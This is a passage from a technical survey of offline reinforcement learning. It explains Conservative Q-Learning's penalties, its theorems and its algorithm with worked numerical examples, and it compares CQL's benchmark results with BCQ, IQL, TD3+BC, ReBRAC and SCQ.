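The simplest version of CQL adds one term to the usual squared error between $Q(s,a)$ and its Bellman target, written here as $y(s,a)$. The new term is the average value of actions drawn from some chosen distribution $\mu(a\mid s)$:

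$$\hat Q^{k+1}\leftarrow\arg\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big].$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the penalty lowers action values. The squared error moves the value of each recorded action back towards its target. The penalty applies only at recorded states because Bellman targets use only those states.

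If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the minimum is easy to find. The terms that involve one action in one state are $\alpha\,\mu(a\mid s)\,Q+\tfrac12\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)(Q-y)^2$, where $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is that action's share of the data in the state. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\,\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

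Dividing by $\hat\pi_\beta$ lowers the value of an action more when the action is rare in the data, because fewer records counteract the penalty by holding the value near its target. If $\mu$ assigns all its probability to one action at a given state, that action's value falls by $2\alpha$ when it makes up half the data for the state and by $100\alpha$ when it makes up 1%.

Each update starts from values that the previous updates have already lowered, so the reductions build up along a trajectory. Theorem 3.1 adds them together. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every recorded state and every action,

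$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)\le Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\frac{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\frac{C_\delta R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s_t,a_t)}}\Big].$$

Both sums start from the pair $(s,a)$ and then follow $\pi$. The last term allows for sampling error in the data, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of records of a pair, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $C_\delta$ depends on how random the environment is and on the chosen confidence level. The allowance for a pair with 100 records is a tenth of the allowance for a pair with one.

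If $\alpha$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the allowance for sampling error, every estimate lies at or below the true value. This is called a pointwise bound. The required $\alpha$ falls as the dataset grows, and without sampling error any positive $\alpha$ is enough.

### Raising the values of recorded actions

A bound on every single value is stricter than necessary. Policy training mostly uses the average value of the actions that the policy takes, $V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q^\pi(s,a)]$, so it is enough to keep that average from being too high. Kumar and colleagues therefore subtract the average value of the recorded actions from the penalty:

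$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big].$$

This two-sided penalty, with the current policy as $\mu$, is still in use. *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for policies that continue to learn online after offline training, takes it as its starting point. The table entry that minimises the new objective is

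$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\Big[\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\Big].$$

An action now loses value only if $\mu$ picks it more often than it appears in the data, and it gains value if $\mu$ picks it less often.

In the three-action example with $\alpha=1$, suppose the policy splits evenly between A and B, and their targets are their true values, 5 and 8. Under the two-sided penalty, A's estimate is $5-(0.5/0.8-1)=5.375$ and B's is $8-(0.5/0.2-1)=6.5$.

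| | Share of data | Share under policy | True value | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 5 | 4.375 | 5.375 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Policy's average | | | 6.5 | 4.94 | 5.94 |

With the two-sided penalty, the estimate for A is 0.375 too high, so the penalty does not give a pointwise lower bound. The policy's average estimate is still below its true value, but by much less than under the one-sided penalty.

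Theorem 3.2 states that this holds in general when $\mu=\pi$. For every recorded state, with high probability,

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s)\le V^{\pi}(s)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t D(s_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\frac{C_\delta R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s_t)}}\Big],$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of records of a state and

$$D(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\Big]=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

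The second expression for $D$ is a sum of squares, so it is never negative and is zero only when the policy matches the data. In the example, $D=0.09/0.8+0.09/0.2=0.5625$, which is the gap between 6.5 and 5.94. If the policy met the same situation at every later step, a discount factor of 0.9 would multiply the gap by ten, to 5.625. The same $D$ appears in a safe-policy-improvement theorem that compares the finished policy with the behaviour policy.

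The upward push must weight each action by how often it appears in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that with any other weighting, some policy's value will be overestimated. Suppose the upward push went entirely to B. For a policy that chooses B 60% of the time, the estimates would be 4.5 for A and 10 for B. Weighted by how often the policy chooses each action, they average 7.8, but the policy's true value is 6.8.

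The guarantee is weakest where the policy follows the data. There $D$ is close to zero, so no penalty weight can make up for sampling error. Action D from the earlier example has a single record, which shows a lucky reward of 10 instead of its true value of 1. If it is the only recorded action in its state, a policy that takes it matches the data exactly. The two-sided penalty then leaves its value at 10, whereas the one-sided penalty would at least subtract $\alpha$. CQL corrects for actions that are rare relative to other actions in the same state but, like the thresholds in BCQ, does not account for how rare the state is.

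### Aiming the penalty at the highest values

In the table above, the policy never chooses C, so neither penalty lowers C's false value of 12. The penalty would begin to lower it only after the next actor step moved the policy to C. Training the critic fully for each new policy takes a lot of computation, so Kumar and colleagues instead let $\mu$ be the distribution over actions with the highest expected value under the current critic, and add a regulariser that keeps it from settling on one action.

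With entropy as the regulariser (a measure of how spread out the choices are), the best $\mu$ has a closed form:

$$\max_\mu\big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]+\mathcal H(\mu)\big\}=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \mu(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

The log-sum-exp on the left is a smooth version of the maximum. For values of 5, 8 and 12 it is 12.02. Substituting it into the two-sided penalty gives the form known as CQL($\mathcal H$):

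$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big].$$

The slope of the penalty with respect to one action's value is $\alpha\,[\mu(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)]$. Gradient descent lowers the value if the slope is positive and raises it if the slope is negative. With $\alpha=1$, the example gives:

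| Action | Current value | $\mu$ | Share of data | Slope | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.001 | 0.8 | −0.799 | up |
| B | 8 | 0.018 | 0.2 | −0.182 | up |
| C | 12 | 0.981 | 0 | +0.981 | down |

The penalty's downward push falls almost entirely on C, the overvalued action, without anyone having to identify C in advance. The slopes add up to zero, so the penalty moves value from C to the recorded actions. A gets over four times as much as B solely because it is more common.

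As C's value falls, so does its share of $\mu$, and the push weakens. If the targets for A and B stay at 5 and 8, A settles near 5.5 and B near 5.95, while C keeps falling ever more slowly. The policy then correctly prefers B, but B's lead over A has shrunk from 3 points to less than half a point. At any $\alpha$ above 1.6, A's value is higher than B's and the policy prefers the worse action. This is an example of the excessive pessimism that can reduce CQL's reward.

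The penalty doesn't grow with the rewards, so the same $\alpha$ would do much less harm if all rewards were ten times larger. A weight that suits one task may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

A variant called CQL($\rho$) replaces the entropy term with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, so $\mu$ is proportional to the previous policy's probability times $e^{Q}$. It is useful when actions have many components and the log-sum-exp is hard to estimate.

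### When the policy changes during training

Theorem 3.2 covers a fixed policy with $\mu=\pi$. In CQL($\mathcal H$), $\mu$ comes from the critic's current values, and the actor may lag behind or run ahead of it. Theorem 3.3 covers this case, ignoring sampling error. Let $\pi_{\hat Q}$ be the policy proportional to $e^{\hat Q^k}$, and suppose the actor's next policy differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation (the share of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other). The estimated value of the next policy is at most its true value if

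$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\hat Q}}\Big[\frac{\pi_{\hat Q}(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\Big]\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,\max_a\frac{\pi_{\hat Q}(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

The left side is the underestimation that the penalty produces, and the right side is the most that the mismatch between the two policies can reduce that underestimation. If $\pi_{\hat Q}$ split evenly between A and B, the left side would be 0.5625 and the largest ratio 2.5. The actor could then differ from $\pi_{\hat Q}$ by up to 22.5 percentage points and the bound would still hold. In practice, this means updating the actor slowly to keep the mismatch small.

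Underestimating a policy's value does not by itself stop the policy from choosing bad actions. Subtracting 100 from every value would give a lower bound and leave the ranking unchanged. Theorem 3.4 is about the ranking. For a large enough weight at each round,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\hat Q^k]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_k}[\hat Q^k]\;>\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[Q^k]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_k}[Q^k],$$

where $Q^k$ is the estimate that exact training without a penalty would give. In other words, CQL moves the comparison in favour of recorded actions and against the actions that $\mu$ picks. Kumar and colleagues call this property gap-expanding.

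In the example with the evenly split policy, the behaviour policy's true average is 5.6 and the other policy's is 6.5. The two-sided penalty leaves the behaviour policy's average at exactly 5.6 but lowers the other policy's to 5.94, which narrows the difference from 0.9 to 0.34. The behaviour policy does not have to have the highest average after the penalty, so the learned policy can still improve on it.

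"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" tests for this effect in networks trained on two Hopper datasets. At recorded states, it compares the value of the recorded action with the highest value among randomly drawn actions. The recorded action generally had the higher value under CQL, whereas a random action generally had the higher value under BEAR. On the expert data, BEAR's gap grew throughout training until the policy's performance eventually collapsed. BEAR's constraint keeps such actions out of the targets, but the critic can still overestimate their values and pull the actor towards them.

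### Actions with no data at all

To simplify the derivation of their theorems, Kumar and colleagues assume that every action appears in the data for every recorded state. This assumption does not fit the problem CQL is meant to solve, in which some actions are unseen. C's share of the data is zero, so the formulas for its value divide by zero. With continuous actions, the same is true of nearly every possible action.

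When values are stored in a table, the one-sided objective has no minimum if $\mu$ gives C any probability. The penalty pushes C's value down and no record in the data counteracts it, so the value falls without limit. One suggested remedy is to clip values at $\pm2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In a neural network, the values of similar actions are linked, which usually limits the fall, but the tabular theory no longer applies. The theorems therefore support the claim that C's value falls, but not how far.

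"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" extends the lower bound to critics that are linear in a set of features, and to neural networks under an approximation that treats each small training step as linear. In both cases, $\alpha$ must also be large enough to cancel errors caused by the critic being unable to represent the true values. The paper leaves a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

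*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gave the first bound on how much data CQL needs when the critic is not a table. It studies a version whose objective also regularizes the policy by its KL divergence from a reference policy. With the best choice of penalty weight, the bound on the shortfall from the best policy is proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}/n}$, so quadrupling the data halves the bound. The number of transitions is $n$, and $C^{\pi^\star}$ measures, in the worst case, how much more often a given action is taken in a given state under the best policy than in the data.

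This result requires the data to include every action that the best policy takes, but not every possible action. However, the KL penalty gives the best policy some chance of taking any action the reference policy takes, so the data must include all of those. The critic's family of functions must also contain the true optimal values, and a second family must contain the Bellman target of every function in the first. Liu and colleagues prove that these conditions on the functions and the data are not enough without something extra, such as the KL penalty.

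The proof gives another explanation of why the penalty makes value estimates conservative. When Bellman errors are small, the critic's value for the starting state is roughly the total recorded reward plus, at each step, the amount by which the soft maximum exceeds the recorded action's value. Overrating unrecorded actions increases this excess and therefore raises the starting value. CQL penalises exactly this excess, so it lowers the estimate for the whole task.

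### The algorithm

For continuous actions, Kumar and colleagues added CQL($\mathcal H$) to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. The change takes about 20 lines of code. Training repeats these steps on batches of recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$:

1. Draw a next action $a'$ from the actor and compute the target from $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, using slowly updated copies of two critics.
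2. At each recorded state, estimate $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ and subtract the value of the recorded action. Call the average difference the gap.
3. With automatic tuning, raise $\alpha$ if the gap is above a threshold $\tau$, and lower it if the gap is below.
4. Adjust the critics to reduce $\alpha$ times the gap plus half the squared error.
5. Adjust the actor to raise $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)]$.

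The actor's learning rate is $3\times10^{-5}$, a tenth of the critics', in line with Theorem 3.3. With discrete actions, there is no actor. The target uses the highest Q-value at the next state, and the program can compute the log-sum-exp exactly.

With continuous actions it has to estimate the log-sum-exp from samples. Kumar and colleagues draw $N=10$ actions uniformly at random and ten from the current policy, and divide each term by the probability density of drawing that action:

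$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{a_i\sim\mathrm{Unif}}\frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)}}{\mathrm{Unif}(a_i)}+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{a_i\sim\pi}\frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)}}{\pi(a_i\mid s)}\Big).$$

The uniform samples can reveal high values anywhere in the action space, while the policy's samples concentrate on the actions it is about to exploit. If an action has many components, twenty samples cover very little of the space, so the estimate becomes noisy. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar estimate and adds samples from the policy at the next state.

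Automatic tuning treats $\alpha$ as a Lagrange multiplier on the gap:

$$\min_Q\max_{\alpha\ge0}\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]-\tau\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big].$$

The designer still has to choose $\tau$. With values of 5, 8 and 12, the gap is $12.02-5.6=6.42$. If all states were like this one, a threshold of 5 would make $\alpha$ rise until C's value fell, while a threshold of 10 would shrink $\alpha$ to zero and leave C at 12.

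Kumar and colleagues found that on human demonstrations, $\tau=10$ sometimes failed to prevent overestimation, and values rose above a million. At $\tau=2$, $\alpha$ sometimes reached the millions and values fell to around minus a million. This may be because the gap can't go below the entropy of the recorded choices, which is 0.5 in the example. If $\tau$ is lower than that entropy, no critic can meet the threshold and $\alpha$ grows forever. The researchers settled on $\tau=10$ for the simulated walking robots and $\tau=5$ for the robot hand and kitchen tasks by looking at the predicted values, without running the policies.

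Automatically tuning $\alpha$ made a large difference in mazes. In one medium-sized maze, the robot reached the goal in 53% of attempts with automatic tuning and 21% with $\alpha$ fixed at 5. The gains were generally smaller on the walking robots. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, later tested different values of the weight $\alpha$ on datasets from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and found that CQL's scores depended heavily on it.

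### The 2020 experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. On its scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, and each result is an average over four training runs. They compared CQL with BEAR, two versions of BRAC (a method that penalises distance from the behaviour policy), plain SAC and behavioural cloning, but not with BCQ.

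Eighteen of the datasets came from three walking or hopping robots, and CQL had the highest score on twelve of these datasets. It trailed the best method by less than four points on the other six: hopper-random, halfcheetah-medium, walker2d-medium, halfcheetah-expert, hopper-expert and hopper-medium-expert. When a single policy had produced the data, CQL usually scored slightly above or below the best competing method.

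CQL's large advantages over other methods came on data from several policies. On Walker2d data that combined random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 91.1 and the best competing method scored 2.7. On the corresponding Hopper data, the scores were 110.5 and 11.1. This is consistent with the method's design, since CQL doesn't have to model a mixture of very different behaviours.

Some of the comparisons are less reliable. Each of the five competitors has exactly the same score on walker2d-medium-expert as on walker2d-mixed, which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows. Later runs of CQL also gave different scores from the original ones. Kim and Oh obtained 17.5 instead of 35.4 on halfcheetah-random, and 75.6 instead of 62.4 on halfcheetah-medium-expert. Different software or dataset versions may explain part of the gap.

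In six maze tasks, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal by joining pieces of recorded routes. CQL($\mathcal H$) scored highest on all six. In the two medium mazes it scored 61.2 and 53.7, while no competing method exceeded 8. In the two large mazes CQL($\mathcal H$) scored about 15, and every competing method scored 0. CQL($\rho$) scored only about 2 to 5 in the medium and large mazes.

The hardest tasks used a robot hand with 24 joints, and some of the data came from human demonstrations. CQL($\rho$) scored 55.8 at turning a pen with the human data, against 34.4 for behavioural cloning. On a second pen dataset, behavioural cloning scored 56.9, against about 40 for both versions of CQL. No method scored above 10 on the other six hand tasks, so even a ninefold improvement there means little. CQL($\mathcal H$) also beat behavioural cloning on three kitchen tasks, where a robot arm had to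 move several objects in sequence, scoring 44 to 51 against 34 to 48.

For discrete actions, "Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" used five Atari games and parts of the DQN history that Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi had collected. It compared CQL with two variants of DQN, QR-DQN and REM. With an apparently random 1% of the history, CQL scored highest on all five games, including Q\*bert, where it scored 14,012 and the better of the two variants scored 384. With 10% of the history, CQL scored highest on three games but scored lower than REM on Seaquest (3,674 against 3,937) and lower than QR-DQN on Asterix (156 against 189).

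On Asterix, CQL did better with 1% of the data than with 10%. The tests fixed the penalty weight at 4 for the smaller dataset and 1 for the larger, so the amount of data may not be the only cause. In another test, which used the first 20% of the history, CQL generally matched or beat both competitors.

### Were the estimates really lower bounds?

On three Hopper datasets, Kumar and colleagues also compared each critic's average predicted value with the discounted return the policy actually earned. A negative difference means the prediction was too low, as the theory requires.

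| Hopper dataset | CQL($\mathcal H$) | One-sided CQL | BEAR | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 66 | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 4 | 885,000 |

Both versions of CQL underestimated the true return every time, and CQL($\mathcal H$) came much closer to it than the one-sided version, as Theorem 3.2 predicts. Taking the lowest value from several critics, a common guard against overestimation, still overestimated badly even with 20 critics. BEAR also overestimated, though its error on the medium data was smaller than CQL's. The comparison covers only one robot and averages over the recorded states, whereas the theorem applies to each state separately.

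A tighter bound did not always produce a better policy. On the medium data, dropping the term that raises the values of recorded actions cut the return from 1,866 to 1,028. On the medium-expert data, dropping it lowered the return only from 3,628 to 3,610, although it left the value estimates more than three times as far below the true values.

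## Which of the two works better, and on what data?

Few studies test BCQ and CQL on the same data. One study using human demonstrations of robot tasks found BCQ clearly better, and another using warehouse records found BCQ steadier. On D4RL's simulated robots, researchers have mostly compared CQL with newer methods, which now beat it on most kinds of data.

### Direct comparisons

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* compares both methods with behavioural cloning on simulated robot arms. In the "can" task, the arm moves a can from one bin to another. In the "square" task, it fits a square nut over a rod. The arm is rewarded only for finishing the task. Some datasets came from a learning program at successive stages of its training, some from one experienced human operator, and some from six operators of varying skill. The table gives success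 rates in per cent for some of the datasets.

| Task | Source of data | Cloning | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Program | 64.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can | One skilled operator | 95.3 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Can | Six operators | 86.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square | One skilled operator | 78.7 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Square | Six operators | 52.7 | 14.0 | 0.7 |

BCQ matched or beat CQL on all 11 datasets. It beat behavioral cloning on both datasets collected by the program but on none of the nine collected by humans. The researchers also built a dataset in which knowing the reward should help most, with one success and one failure from each starting position. Trained on it, cloning succeeded 64% of the time, BCQ 44.7% and CQL 6%.

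A further test points to BCQ's critic as the cause. The researchers gave BCQ's action sampler the same design and settings as the cloned policy, so the two differed only in how they chose among sampled actions. Cloning took one at random, while BCQ took the one with the highest estimated value. On the can task with data from one skilled operator, cloning succeeded 95.3% of the time and BCQ 32%, so the critic's choice was much worse than a random one. One possible reason is that people act partly on what they remember, while the critic's estimates don't use earlier states. Cloning with a memory of recent states did much better than plain cloning on most of the harder tasks.

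*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) trained BCQ, CQL and a third method, TD3+BC, five times each. It scored the policies with fitted Q evaluation, in which another learned Q-function estimates a policy's total reward. By this measure, CQL improved on the existing controller by 23%, BCQ by 10.5% and TD3+BC by 9.9%. But CQL's average immediate reward was 114% worse than the existing controller's, and its individual runs ranged from 17% better to 226% worse. BCQ's runs all stayed within about 4% of the controller.

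Both CQL figures could be right if the learned policies gave up early reward to gain more later. However, fitted Q evaluation is prone to extrapolation error, so the 23% may be unreliable.

### Three newer rivals

TD3+BC, the minimalist method mentioned earlier, adds a cloning term to the actor's objective but leaves the critic's targets unchanged.

ReBRAC (2023) extends TD3+BC by also lowering the critic's target when the policy's next action differs from the recorded one, so it both constrains the policy and penalises values. It also uses larger networks, larger training batches and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes TD3+BC as roughly ReBRAC without the critic penalty or the other changes.

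Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains its critic without evaluating any action outside the data. It learns a value $V(s)$ for each state by minimising a lopsided squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

and uses $r+\gamma V(s')$ as the critic's target. The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau$ above 0.5, $V(s)$ moves from the average recorded value towards the highest. In the three-action example, $\tau=0.9$ gives $V(s)\approx7.08$, between the average of 5.6 and B's value of 8. C has no effect.

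IQL then clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher values. With weights of $e^{Q-V}$, the policy would choose B about 83% of the time, although B makes up only 20% of the data.

### Expert data, mixed data and joined routes

*UNIQ* (2026) lists scores for these methods on nine D4RL datasets. The scores come from CORL, a library of reference implementations. The averages below cover three simulated robots.

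| Source of data | Cloning | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half-trained policy | 53.0 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 84.0 |
| That policy's training history | 29.1 | 64.9 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 69.1 | 100.7 | 101.5 | 104.6 | 108.4 |

TD3+BC constrains only the policy and CQL penalises only values, so comparing them is almost a direct comparison of the two ideas. The two methods score nearly the same on the first and third kinds of data. CQL leads by six points on training histories, but only because of Hopper, where it scored 95.1 against 64.4. On Walker2d, TD3+BC scored higher, with 85.6 against 73.1.

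The two differ little on pure expert data. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for CQL, TD3+BC and IQL that are within four points of one another on the HalfCheetah and Hopper expert data. Its Walker2d expert scores for these three methods are identical to the medium-expert ones, which suggests a copying error.

Cloning is often hard to beat on expert data, but *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) finds that offline reinforcement learning can do better even with expert data alone, for example when rewards are sparse. Offline reinforcement learning trained on sufficiently noisy data can also beat cloning trained on expert data, especially on long tasks. Sparse rewards alone do not ensure an advantage, since the robot-arm tasks also had sparse rewards and cloning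 won there.

The methods differ more when a policy must join pieces of different trajectories. For D4RL's two large ant mazes, Shimizu and colleagues list scores of 0 and 0 for TD3+BC, 15.8 and 14.9 for CQL, and 42.5 and 27.6 for IQL. TD3+BC's cloning term may partly explain its low scores, because it pulls the policy towards every recorded turn, including wrong ones. But ReBRAC also has such a term and does well in a similar maze from OGBench, a newer collection of tasks. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) lists average scores of about 81 for ReBRAC and 53 for IQL over five tasks in that maze.

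### Does CQL penalise too much?

Both methods can be too cautious. Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021) note in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that underestimating uncertainty fails to correct for gaps in the data, while overestimating it makes the policy too conservative. Critics of CQL argue that it is too conservative even about actions that the data support.

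In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) mixed random and expert records for Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Each dataset held a million samples, and the random share ranged from 50% to 90%. CQL's score fell as that share rose. The drop alone does not prove that CQL was too cautious, because the number of expert samples also fell from 500,000 to 100,000.

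Their remedy has two parts. They group similar records automatically and give rare groups more weight in training, so that a few expert runs are not lost among many random ones. They also strengthen the term in CQL that raises the values of recorded actions, multiplying it by $1+\delta$. In a table, the value that minimises the new objective is

$$\hat Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1-\delta\Big].$$

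Every value therefore rises by $\alpha\delta$. In the earlier example with an evenly split policy and $\alpha=1$, CQL estimated the policy's average value at 5.94 instead of 6.5. Setting $\delta=0.5$ raises the estimate to 6.44, but $\delta=1$ raises it to 6.94, which is too high. The theory rules this out by requiring that $\delta$ never exceed $D(s)$, the measure of how far the policy has moved from the data. But Zhang and colleagues used one fixed $\delta$, which can exceed $D(s)$ wherever the policy stays close to the data. When they set it high, value estimates tended towards infinity and the policy received almost no reward.

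With suitable settings, the method scored 96.8 on Hopper data from a half-trained policy, while CQL scored 58.0 in its original paper. On mixtures of random and expert data, the method's score fell much more slowly than CQL's as the random share grew for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Hopper, the two scored about the same except at a 90% random share, where the method was slightly ahead. Zhang and colleagues varied $\delta$ and the number of groups but did not test either part of the remedy alone, so it is unclear which part helped.

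Shimizu and colleagues object that CQL also lowers the values of actions in or near the data, where a neural network can often interpolate accurately. Their method, strategically conservative Q-learning (SCQ), penalises an action only if it is far from any recorded action. In the three-action example, it would leave A at 5 and B at 8 and lower only C.

Like BCQ, SCQ uses a VAE. SCQ measures distance by having the VAE reconstruct each action the policy proposes, and it penalises the action if the reconstruction error exceeds the average error on the dataset. Some recorded actions also have above-average errors, so SCQ can penalise actions within the data. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge such misclassification as a limitation.

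"Strategically Conservative Q-Learning" (SCQ) proves that, under a linear model of the environment, SCQ can produce value estimates that lie between CQL's and the true values. The proof sets SCQ's penalty weight to a fraction of CQL's. Lowering CQL's weight would also bring its estimates closer to the true values, so the theorem does not show that the improvement comes from choosing which actions to penalise.

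SCQ averaged 80.3 on 15 robot datasets, compared with 70.4 for CQL, and 79.2 on six ant mazes, compared with 50.6. Most of the competing scores came from earlier papers. In five of the six mazes, SCQ also had a cloning term in the actor's objective, which CQL lacks. On the four medium and large mazes, SCQ averaged 71.9 with its penalty and 64.8 without it, while CQL averaged 36.4, so much of SCQ's advantage there must come from something other than the penalty. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, however, removing the penalty cut SCQ's score from 98.8 to 13.4.

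Zhao, Huang and Yuan (2022) make a similar criticism of IQL in *DCE*, arguing that its weighted cloning can miss a better action close to the recorded ones. They keep IQL's way of training $V(s)$, but train an ordinary actor and add an adjustable penalty on the values of its actions.

### Settings and hidden tuning

The best penalty weight varies so much that it complicates every comparison. Shimizu and colleagues chose a separate weight for each dataset, from 0.05 to 15. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount, but its experiments still included a search over CQL weights of 0.5, 5 and 10. ReBRAC benefits from tuning too. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a recommended ReBRAC critic penalty for HalfCheetah that is 100 times larger for medium-expert data than for the training history.

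Other settings matter just as much. In the robot-arm experiments, a learning rate ten times smaller cut CQL's success at lifting a cube from 92.7% to 21.3% on one operator's data. On the program's data, turning off automatic tuning of the penalty weight cut it from 64% to 8%. BCQ was equally sensitive to its settings. Turning on its perturbation network cut its success on the can task from 88.7% to 8% on one skilled operator's data.

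*RankQ* (2026) reran published code and found that, even with identical settings, CQL's scores varied widely between random seeds on several D4RL tasks, contrary to the original report.

Researchers often find good settings by running many trained policies in the test environment, although offline learning is meant to avoid such trials. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore included these trials in their evaluation. For each method, they trained 20 policies with randomly chosen settings, then repeatedly simulated a designer using a limited number of test runs to pick the best of eight policies.

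No method did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of test runs on five of them, and IQL did so on four. More testing sometimes led to a worse choice, because some policies had a few excellent runs but a poor average.

### Where BCQ and CQL stand now

By 2025, CQL had become a baseline that newer methods were expected to beat. Jackson and colleagues reimplemented it but left it out of an algorithm that combines parts of many methods, because its "substandard performance does not justify its complexity". They did not reimplement BCQ. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that plain behavior cloning generally beats CQL on tasks where the robot's only input is camera images, and that a tuned ReBRAC slightly beats cloning.

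*OGBench* (2024), which introduced the newer tasks, tested six methods, including forms of IQL and cloning but neither BCQ nor CQL. On these tasks, *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) reports an average of 74.8 for its updated ReBRAC, 22.5 points above the next-best method. It also reports an average of 90.2 for the updated method on D4RL's ant mazes. The paper's main comparison also leaves out BCQ and CQL.

On D4RL's simulated robots, *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a score of 92.8 for a policy that can represent several distinct ways of acting, against 74.9 for TD3+BC and 73.2 for IQL. The comparison again leaves out CQL and BCQ. Researchers still use CQL as a starting point for new penalties, and Kim and Oh compare their method with four recent extensions of CQL.

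### Is the critic really the weak point?

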